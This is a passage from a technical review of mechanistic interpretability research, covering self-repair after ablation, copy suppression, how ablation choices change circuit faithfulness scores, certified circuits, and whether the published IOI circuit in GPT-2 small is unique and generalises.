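They traced another part of the self-repair to individual MLP neurons. Some neurons partly cancel what an earlier head has written, which is called erasure. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron then subtracts 0.7, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7. A small number of neurons accounted for much of this self-repair. In Llama-7B's final MLP layer, which has 11,008 neurons, the most active one made up for at least a tenth of an ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

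### Copy suppression and the negative heads

Something similar to erasure explains the Negative Name Movers, the two heads in the IOI circuit that push against the right answer. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text. In their example, "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a repeat of "love". Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which raises the probability of "war". They call this copy suppression. On the IOI task the repeated word is the correct answer, so a head that usually prevents mistakes appears to hurt performance.

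Some of the evidence comes directly from the head's weights. For 96% of the vocabulary, a query that represents a prediction of a token matches that same token most strongly. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most.

The researchers then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from mean-ablating the head's direct effect. By this measure, copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. That is an unusually thorough explanation of a single component, though it leaves open when the head suppresses and by how much.

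Copy suppression leads to self-repair because a head that suppresses a prediction has less to suppress once the prediction weakens. McDougall and colleagues ablated the Name Movers on IOI prompts and added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total.

Most of the remainder came from backup heads. When the Name Movers promote "Mary", the negative heads attend to "Mary" more and lower its logit, while the backup heads attend to it less and so copy it less. Ablating the Name Movers reverses both effects, and each reversal raises the logit difference.

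It is less clear what the backup heads detect. McDougall and colleagues removed the direction in the Name Movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary", and most backup heads behaved much as before. They must respond to some other part of that output, which nobody has identified.

### How the balance changes with model size

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated heads that retrieve the right name in the IOI task. They split the resulting self-repair into three parts that sum exactly to the total: weaker copy suppression, the net response of all other heads and MLP layers, and normalisation. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, total repair was 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from the other components and 0.14 from normalisation.

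In Pythia models, repair shrank sharply with model size. When the ablated heads had been contributing 0.5 to the logit difference, repair in the 410-million-parameter model came to about 0.55, so the model did very slightly better after the ablation. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the logit difference fell by 0.38, so only about a quarter of the 0.5 was repaired. Much of the gap between the two models came from copy suppression, which subtracted about 1.1 logits in the intact smaller model and 0.2 in the intact larger one.

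This suggests that an ablation sweep may miss more in a small model such as GPT-2 small than in a large one. Self-repair can still be substantial in large models, however. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% restoration in a 7-billion-parameter model, though they used a different task and ablated whole layers.

### Learned function or by-product?

Researchers disagree about whether self-repair is something models learn or a side effect of ablation. One argument for a side effect is that ablation can put a network into a state that no prompt would produce, and training gives a model no obvious reason to cope with such states. McGrath and colleagues note that robustness to damage that never happens in use looks like a waste of parameters. Their untested conjecture is that training updates occasionally break components, so backups help while the model is still learning.

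Self-repair from normalisation is the clearest example of a by-product, because the rescaling is arithmetic and would happen whatever the model had learned. Rushing and Nanda had first assumed that self-repair was a function of the model, and this finding made them more cautious. They recommend freezing the normalisation scale during ablations and avoiding zero ablation. Copy suppression is learned, but it normally serves to stop the model from repeating words. It causes self-repair only because ablation leaves it less to suppress.

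Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, extend this explanation to self-repair in general. They argue that an ablation only shows a component at one setting, so it cannot distinguish a backup that switches on after a failure from a component that always responds in proportion to its input. They therefore varied the signal gradually. On a scale they call λ, an upstream component carries its normal signal at 1, no signal about the answer at 0 and the signal for the opposite answer at −1. They then fitted a straight line to each later component's contribution:

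contribution = own + γλ

A component with negative γ, which they call a counterweight, contributes more to the right answer as the upstream signal weakens.

They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 downstream components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at two intermediate settings with a typical error of 9% of each component's range, and there was no sign of a switch. On the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked for it on the true-or-false task. This is far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure might suggest, but the intervention reversed a signal instead of removing a head, and reversing a signal need not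 shorten the residual stream.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition that already existed before the ablation. The straight line is good evidence against a sudden switch, but it does not show that the opposition existed beforehand. For example, a component with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes 0 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is removed and 2 when the signal is reversed. It counts as a counterweight, but it opposed nothing before the ablation and behaves just like a backup that fills in gradually. The documented backup heads are closer to this case, since Gong and colleagues found that, as a group, they already added to the right answer before the ablation.

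Rushing and Nanda suggest that a model might learn such heads because each layer refines a draft of the final prediction, an idea they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Several heads can then do the same job, with a later head acting only if earlier ones have not already done it. Two observations about the backup heads support this. They sometimes move names on ordinary text without any ablation, and they also start moving names when they receive the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. Moving names is therefore part of their normal behavior. Induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to be repaired in the same way, so the hypothesis does not fit every case.

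Other experiments make it unlikely that the backup heads respond to just any disturbance. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for ones at similar depths to the Name Movers whose removal did about as much damage and shifted the model's output similarly. Removing these sets did not bring out the backup heads, which ranked slightly below chance, at 0.40. Freezing the normalisation scale raised the score for finding the true backups from 0.94 to 0.98.

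Self-repair also occurs when heads are damaged but not removed. Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to round the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

There is little evidence on how self-repair develops in training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that repair of Name Mover 9.9 grew as a model was fine-tuned on the IOI task. It suggests that dropout and a growing number of backup heads together caused this, but does not test that explanation. Gupta and colleagues followed four Pythia models through training and found that copy suppression broadly rose and fell with how much more strongly the middle layers favoured the right name than the final output did. That would make sense if suppression develops to correct the excess,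 but they did not manipulate either one.

The evidence best fits the view that self-repair comes partly from learned components that have ordinary uses and happen to compensate when something upstream fails, and partly from the arithmetic of normalisation. Nobody has shown that training selects for repair itself. The difference between these mechanisms matters for localization, because a backup head that takes over the copying belongs in an account of how the model can do the task, but a change in the normalisation scale is not evidence of where the task is done. A single drop in the logit difference mixes the two effects.

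## Circuit faithfulness scores and how they depend on the ablation

Self-repair distorts the scores of single components, while the faithfulness score of a whole circuit depends heavily on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for the IOI circuit, meaning that the circuit's logit difference was 87% of the full model's.

A score above 100% means the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the whole model does, and a negative score means the circuit favours the wrong name. Since the circuit is meant to match the model, a score of 150% is as far off as one of 50%.

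Miller and colleagues retested the same circuit with small changes to the procedure that another researcher might reasonably have made. Some changes raised the faithfulness score a good deal, and others lowered it.

### The six choices

Miller and colleagues list six choices that anyone testing a circuit by ablation must make. The last column gives the choices Wang and colleagues made to get their faithfulness score of 87%.

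| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | layers, heads and MLP layers, neurons, or smaller features | attention heads |
| Component type | nodes, edges or branches | nodes |
| Replacement value | zero, noise, mean or resample | mean |
| Token positions | treat all positions alike, or keep each component only where the circuit uses it | specific positions |
| Direction | ablate in a clean run, or restore in a corrupted run | ablate in a clean run |
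| Set | the circuit, or everything outside it | everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Nodes, edges and branches differ in how far an ablation spreads. A node is a component's whole output, so ablating it changes the input to every later component. An edge is the connection between two components, and ablating it changes only the input to the receiving component. A branch is a complete path from the model's input to its output. Causal scrubbing, on which the IOI circuit did badly, works on branches. The number of branches grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller and colleagues left branches out of their experiments.

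The expected result depends on whether activations are ablated or restored, and on whether this is done to the circuit or to everything else. On a clean prompt, ablating everything outside the circuit should leave the behaviour intact, while ablating the circuit should destroy it. On a corrupted prompt, restoring the circuit's clean activations should bring the behaviour back, while restoring everything else should not. Researchers use both ablation outside the circuit and restoration of the circuit to show that a circuit is enough for the task, but restoration is the more lenient test because the restored activations pass clean information along every connection, including those the circuit leaves out.

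### How the IOI score moved

Miller and colleagues argue that scores are sensitive to all six choices, but on the IOI circuit they varied only three: component type, replacement value and token positions. They also looked at the prompts and the averaging. For the other three choices (granularity, direction and set), they give reasons to expect an effect but no measurements.

Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis specifies connections between heads at particular token positions, so the version that matches it best ablates edges separately at each position. Its median score was well over 100%. By this measure, the circuit alone does the task better than the full model, which suggests that connections outside the circuit normally suppress the correct answer.

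Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically clear for nodes but not for edges.

Treating all token positions alike also lowered the score, even though it ablates less of the model. A test that distinguishes positions ablates more because it removes even the circuit's listed heads at positions where the circuit does not use them. On Heimersheim and Janiak's circuit for completing Python docstrings, though, distinguishing positions did give low scores. Miller and colleagues conclude that this circuit performs significant computation at positions that its description leaves out.

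Smaller details also affected the IOI score. It rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations (Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template). It was also higher for sentences that name the subject first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", than for those that name the indirect object first.

Even the arithmetic made a difference. Suppose there are just two prompts:

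| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing, which here gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first and then averaging the percentages gives 137.5%, so the same data can put the circuit slightly below the model or far above it. Averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores on the real IOI prompts.

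The example also shows how a single prompt can produce an absurd percentage. If the model is nearly undecided, with a logit difference of 0.01, and the circuit's logit difference is 1, the circuit scores 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Small denominators probably explain these outliers, so they are weak evidence against the circuit. The spread among ordinary prompts is a more serious problem. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so an average of 87% describes many individual prompts badly. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

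### When the ablation changes the task

Miller and colleagues used models with a known algorithm to study how this sensitivity affects finding circuits. The tool Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such model reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are x. For the sequence y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

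The working parts of this model are the input, one MLP layer, one attention head and the output. Whether the direct connection from the input to the head belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation. The head uses this connection only for the position of each letter, and positions are the same in every prompt. Resample ablation therefore replaces the position information with an identical copy, so the model works as before and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the position information, so the circuit has to include the connection.

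Conmy and colleagues, who introduced the automated circuit-finding method ACDC, had used compiled models to test ACDC and two other methods. Their reference circuit was the one required under zero ablation, but all three methods used resample ablation or an approximation to it, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit required under resample ablation as the reference. They also adapted the two other methods, which had worked on nodes, to work on edges. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly, both on this model and on one that reverses a sequence. ACDC already worked on edges, so the mismatch in ablation explains why it had not fully recovered the circuit before.

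Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not determine a best circuit, because the ablation partly defines the task. In their example, a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the components that determine that a name should come next should use zero ablation. A researcher who takes it for granted that a name comes next, and wants to know only how the model picks the right one, should use mean ablation.

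This also happens in models that learn their own algorithms. In a Python code task from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the two prompts in each pair shared a variable name, so activation patching ignored the part of the circuit that copies the name to the final token. In early experiments, good scores were much easier to get with patching than with mean ablation, but the circuits found with patching were unsatisfying.

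Resampling can also make a task harder. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model left it about 33% accurate, the rate expected from guessing. Resample ablation reduced the accuracy of both the fully ablated model and the circuit to 0%, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport. The circuit had to overcome evidence for a wrong answer, whereas mean ablation only removed information from the rest of the model. Nanda and colleagues, who studied this circuit, were trying to find where recall happens, not list every component, so the 0% accuracy does not refute their findings.

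Some of the variation, however, comes from measurement choices that do not change what the circuit has to do, such as how many prompts to use when computing a mean and whether to divide before averaging. The 87% depends on these choices too, so specifying the task is not enough to justify that figure over the alternatives.

Some researchers now repeat their main experiments with another ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation and then repeats its experiments with mean ablation, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares removal with patching in two directions. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for the IOI backup heads with zero, mean, resampled and random Gaussian values. Their method scored between 0.94 and 0.97 across the four, while ranking heads by single ablations scored between 0.60 and 0.75. The claim that those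 heads take over therefore depends much less on the ablation than the circuit's faithfulness score does.

### Choosing between circuits of the same size

A faithfulness score that changes with the ablation would still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of circuits with equal numbers of components, so that neither could score higher by being larger. They used four tasks with published circuits, including IOI, and ten smaller models built to contain a known circuit.

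They gave each circuit two scores. F is faithfulness, here a measure of how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the model's on 100 prompts. (It is the negative of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) Q is the share of runs on 100 other prompts in which the circuit gives the same answer as the model, or, on one task, a correct answer. If B is the circuit with the better behaviour and W the one with the worse, faithfulness misranks the pair when

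Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

Geng and colleagues ran ACDC and three other automated methods 30 times per task and compared the circuits each method returned. On the four tasks with published circuits, faithfulness under resample ablation misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of circuit pairs, depending on the method. Pooled over the methods, the rate was 18.0% under resample ablation, 27.6% under mean ablation and 41.2% under zero ablation.

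They blame what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit normally take input from components outside it. When a test replaces that outside input, the circuit's components compute from unusual inputs, and the circuit may score well because it happens to still work with the replacements.

To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals. If a circuit keeps head Y but excludes its connection from head X, resampling gives Y the output X produced on another prompt. Restoring the connection gives Y the output X produces in the intact model on the current prompt. They tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair and counted a success if any set corrected the ranking on both groups of prompts. This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough, typically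 17 individual connections.

The argument has a gap, because Q is itself measured under resample ablation. A circuit has no behaviour until something fills in the rest of the network, so Q shows only which circuit is better under resampling, not which is better in an undistorted context. The higher misranking rates under mean and zero ablation therefore show that those ablations often rank circuits differently from resampling, not that the resampling ranking is right. This extends Miller and colleagues' finding, since the ablation affects which of two circuits a researcher would choose as well as the score of each circuit.

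Most of the misrankings under resampling also involved tiny gaps in Q. On the four published-circuit tasks, the median gap was 0.67 percentage points. Each circuit ran on each prompt with three different sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt that gap is two answers out of 300. A new sample of prompts could easily reverse it. Among discovered circuits, only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a gap of 5 points or more. F and Q would also disagree sometimes without any context distortion, because a small shift in probabilities can change the top answer when two answers are close, while a large shift may leave it unchanged.

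The restoration experiment is better evidence, since Geng and colleagues chose pairs with a gap of at least half a point that were misranked on both groups of prompts. It shows that a ranking can depend on a handful of replaced signals, but not that the intact signals corrected the ranking because they were the right ones. With up to 50 attempts per pair, other changes of similar size might have flipped many rankings too, and they ran no matched random controls. It would also help to know how often the same search makes a correct ranking wrong. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute itself.

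Their results on the IOI circuit are more reassuring. They made 180 altered versions of the circuit by swapping some of its 963 edges for edges outside it, and compared each version with the original. For each score, the table shows how many of the 180 pairs had the circuit with the worse behaviour scoring better.

| Score | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between output probabilities | 8 | 61 | 7 |
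| Logit difference | 4 | 9 | 142 |
| Difference in probability | 4 | 7 | 143 |

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and the logit difference, a combination that misranked only 9 pairs. Mean ablation did badly when the score was the match between output probabilities, and zero ablation did badly with the other two scores. So it is hard to call any ablation reliable without naming the score.

The published circuit also did well on Q, giving the model's answer 99% of the time on prompts that Geng and colleagues had set aside for testing. A random set of edges of the same size would not match the model this often. Replacing 5% of the edges lowered average agreement to 95%, replacing 20% lowered it to 66%, and replacing half lowered it to 53%, which is close to guessing between two names. By the same test, the published docstring circuit agreed with its model only 34% of the time.

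The 99% is compatible with Miller and colleagues' unstable percentages because it measures only which answer wins. A circuit that doubles or halves the model's preference for "Mary" still answers "Mary". Geng and colleagues also used only sentences that name the indirect object first. Within those limits, the result is good evidence that the listed connections are enough to pick the right name, even when the other signals come from unrelated prompts. But the strength of the circuit's preference for that name, relative to the full model's, depends on the test.

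### Certifying a circuit for many replacement values

Another response is to stop choosing a single replacement value and require the circuit to work for a whole range of them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a circuit patching-robust if, for each reference input x,

‖circuit(x, with the rest set to α) − model(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α in the range.

Here α stands for the activations of everything outside the circuit, and δ is the largest error the researcher will accept. The range contains every value α can take as the input varies over a continuous region, such as all images that differ slightly from a given one.

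No finite number of tests can cover a continuous range, so Hadad and colleagues use a neural network verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output. They join two copies of the network. The first runs in full on an input z from the region. The second runs on x, but everything outside the circuit takes its activations from the first copy. The verifier then tries to prove that the error stays within δ for every z. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and remove components one at a time, as long as the verifier can still prove this bound.

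Depending on the dataset, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found by ordinary zero or mean ablation in small image classifiers stayed within the allowed error over the whole range of replacement values. All the certified circuits did, as the method guarantees, and they were about the same size. So, at least in these models, a circuit that passes with one replacement value can fail with a nearby one.

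The certificates can also keep a circuit search from stopping too early. Under an ordinary test, adding a component to a circuit can make it less faithful, so a search that removes one component at a time may stop when two could still be removed together. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components never breaks the certificate if it covers changes to the input as well as to the replacement values, the range of replacements is at least as wide as the range of inputs, and any mixture of allowed activations is also allowed. The search then ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without breaking the certificate.

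The researcher still has to choose the range, though. A certificate for small changes to an image doesn't cover larger ones, and swapping "John" for another name is not a small continuous change. Miller and colleagues' point therefore applies here too, except that the range of replacements, rather than a single value, is now part of the task's definition.

Scale is the more immediate limit. Ordinary ablation took less than a second per circuit on average, while certification took from about three minutes on the easiest dataset to 90 minutes on the hardest. Hadad and colleagues say that current verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also notes that this kind of work is confined to small models.

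*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) brings verification closer to language models by proving a narrower claim. It checks whether a circuit makes the same decision as a simple program, and whether that decision stays the same under every small change at a chosen point inside the network. To do this for a model the size of GPT-2, the paper removes the normalisation layers after training and replaces some attention heads with programs. It then verifies a three-edge circuit that closes quotation marks. The proof covers the altered model on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts.

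Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do work with GPT-2 small and the IOI task, but they certify something else: that a component's place in the circuit would survive small edits to the set of prompts. They run a circuit-finding method on many random subsets of the prompts and keep the components that it selects in more than a fraction τ of them. If each subset drops any given prompt with probability p, the decision holds, with high confidence, for up to r additions, deletions or substitutions, where

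r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

For example, with τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5. On the language tasks, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges at equal or better accuracy. The guarantee covers only changes to the prompts, so a different replacement value could still produce a different circuit.

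## Whether a published circuit is unique and holds on other inputs

A faithfulness score compares one circuit with one model on one set of prompts, so it cannot show whether the circuit is unique or generalizes. Even if the circuit scores well under every reasonable ablation, a different circuit might pass the same tests equally well, and the original might stop matching the model on inputs that the researchers did not use to find it.

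### Every circuit in a tiny network

Researchers can check every possible circuit in a small enough network, but GPT-2 small has far too many. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every subnetwork by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

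Each of these circuits also had many possible interpretations. For example, a network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which involve different intermediate steps. For each neuron in a circuit, Méloux and colleagues listed the logic gates that fitted its activations. They found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, and 45,543 in total.

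They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could represent each intermediate step. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' values with the values from another input and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Across the two algorithms, 159 different ways of assigning steps to neurons passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. These interventions therefore did not settle which algorithm the network uses, or where.

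Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on more logic gates at once lowered the number, up to about four gates, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason networks have so many interpretations.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four distinct inputs, so a wrong circuit can more easily give the right output on all of them. The 85 also include every subnetwork with perfect accuracy, so some may differ only by a harmless extra connection. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were only three neurons wide.

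Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since any explanation that works may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a network. But a localization claim needs more, because if 85 circuits pass the same test, passing it is weak evidence that the components in one of them are responsible for the behavior.

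### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in real language models. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. They used the same task for four bands of words, sorted by how common the words are in the models' training text, and added a control condition that drew words in proportion to their frequency.

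The circuits came from ACDC, which goes through a model's connections and removes each one whose signal can be replaced with its value from a corrupted prompt without changing the output much. Running it on each combination of five Pythia models, five conditions and three prompt samples gave 75 circuits. The table compares the smallest model with the largest.

| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
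| Overlap between two circuits from the same band | 79.5% | 38.5% |
| Overlap between circuits from different bands | 76.3% | 36.6% |
| Share of connections found in all five conditions | 73.7% | 27.2% |
| Share of the full circuit's accuracy those connections recover alone | 71.4% | 13.7% |
| Accuracy gained by adding one band's own connections, tested on that band | 12.2 points | 75.6 points |
| The same, tested on the other bands | 9.9 points | 73.3 points |

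Overlap here is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It was slightly but reliably higher within a band than between bands. However, connections that ACDC found for only one band helped the other bands almost as much (last two rows). This is evidence against the idea that the models process rare and common words differently, which the diagrams alone might suggest.

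Bayat Makou and colleagues then kept only the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In the four models above 70 million parameters, these connections closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the full circuit and the connections common to all five conditions. They also swapped the model's internal state at the final token between prompts from different bands. In those four models, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

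To check that their tests could detect a difference, they also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the models used different components for the two rules. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

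However, the 75 circuits are not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found on more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger. In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, where circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

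The circuits agreed more on which heads do the copying. In Pythia-1B, every head that Bayat Makou and colleagues labelled an induction head had connections that appeared in all five conditions. This is consistent with a single mechanism that ACDC recovers incompletely and differently each time. The researchers do not rule out that the models also contain several independent routes to the answer, which would produce the same variation.

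### Scores that hide the differences

Source-level scoring, a common way of scoring circuits, makes these differences hard to see. It keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. Suppose a circuit includes the connection from head X to head Y but not the one from X to head Z. Source-level scoring still gives Z the clean signal from X, while edge-level scoring gives Z a corrupted one.

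In Pythia-1.4B, the connections common to all five conditions reached about 12% accuracy under edge-level scoring and 97% under source-level scoring. In Pythia-70M, the difference was 22 percentage points. Source-level scoring restores many of the connections that differ between competing circuits, so it is poorly suited to choosing between them. However, Miller and colleagues found on the IOI circuit that edge-level scores are not always lower.

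Circuits can also change with the wording of the prompts. Anani and colleagues cite another 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues, in which a gradient-based search returned markedly different circuits when the prompts for the same behaviour were paraphrased. As a remedy, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping what a majority of runs find. This is a simpler form of the voting used to produce Anani and colleagues' certified circuits.

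Voting can discard necessary connections when the variation comes from redundancy. If either of two routes is enough for the task and each run keeps one at random, each route appears in about half the runs. A strict vote drops both, leaving a circuit that cannot do the task. Something like this may explain why the connections common to all five conditions recovered so little accuracy in the largest model.

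### Stricter tests of the IOI circuit

Researchers can check for a rival to the IOI circuit without finding it, by asking whether the rest of the model still carries information about the task. This is one of three tests that Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied to six circuits:

- **Equivalence.** On a randomly chosen prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
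- **Independence.** After the circuit is knocked out, how well the remainder does on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

The two circuits compiled into a model by hand passed all three tests, and a circuit for induction passed two. The IOI circuit failed all three, as did a circuit for the greater-than task, which is to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

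These failures are not equally serious. A circuit that is slightly weaker than the model on every prompt would fail the equivalence test, even if it always gave the same answer. The minimality test removes connections one at a time, so it tends to reject links to backup heads, unlike Wang and colleagues' version.

Failing the independence test matters more for uniqueness, because it means that the parts of GPT-2 small outside the published circuit still reflect how well the model does on a given prompt. This contradicts the idea that the listed connections are solely responsible for that performance, though the remaining parts may not form a second working circuit. Shi and colleagues add that the published circuits are far from random subnetworks.

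### The worst prompts

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the IOI circuit's worst failures in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They paired each of 1,000 IOI prompts with each of 1,000 prompts that supplied the replacement activations, and measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's for all million pairs.

The divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. If the model were certain of its answer, a divergence of 5.15 would mean the circuit gave that answer a probability of about 0.6%. The worst case was an input in which Tiffany and Sean go to the house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The model's top answer was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them". A test that compares only the logits of the two names would not detect that failure.

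Much of this arose because the replacement prompts could mention a different place and object. Wang and colleagues' account gives the place and object no role, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso consider the test fair. When they kept both the same in each pair, the average divergence fell to 0.59, or a probability of about 55% on the same scale. The worst pairs were still more than 15 standard deviations above that average. For those pairs, the circuit confidently predicted the subject or a name from the replacement prompt.

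Many of the prompts where the circuit did worst in the first test involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. They did not identify those parts, and the dataset had only eight objects. The greater-than circuit did better, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

### New sentence forms

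Wang and colleagues tested only the full model on sentences that mention the indirect object again. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the circuit as well. One variant adds "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, and another adds both that sentence and "Mary sat on a bench".

| Mentions of "Mary" | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
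|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The extra mentions hardly reduce the circuit's performance, although its supposed algorithm discards repeated names. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The published circuit lets the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads pass on information from the second "John" but not from other repeated names. Mean ablation removes the corresponding information at the second "Mary", so the S-Inhibition Heads receive a signal to avoid "John" and no competing signal about "Mary".

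In the full model, S-Inhibition Head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the circuit it attends mainly to "John". In effect, the test supplies the circuit with information about which name is wrong. Ordinary IOI sentences cannot reveal this, because only the wrong name occurs twice in them.

Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. Both new circuits used all the original heads and added connections from the extra words, with 92% of connections overlapping for two mentions of "Mary" and 85% for three. The researchers conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads, but the published circuit as a whole matches the model very poorly, at 259%, and its description of where the heads get their information was too narrow even for a sentence three words longer.

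The circuit can also depend on word order. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt by following the signals that drive attention. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clearly separate groups, one for prompts that name the indirect object first and one for prompts that name the subject first. Within each group, differences in template wording produced no clear subgroups.

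Wang and colleagues used both orders, so their single diagram may combine two different patterns of signals. But the clusters do not prove that the model has two mechanisms. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one group works on prompts from the other. That test is needed because very different circuits did the same job in the copying experiments.

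### Rediscovery and replication

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm, ACDC, to recover much of what other researchers had found by hand. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, and all 68 belonged to the manually found circuit. On the IOI task, they report that it tended to miss the Negative Name Mover Heads. The overlap is good evidence that the original researchers did not pick their components arbitrarily. It is weaker evidence that the circuits are complete, because ACDC relies on the same kind of patching and can miss the same components.

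Tigges and colleagues (2024) tracked the IOI circuit throughout training in Pythia models of various sizes, up to 2.8 billion parameters. Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise the results as showing that individual components changed but the algorithm stayed the same. This supports Wang and colleagues' account of the algorithm's steps more than their list of heads. The steps are therefore also unlikely to be peculiar to GPT-2 small.

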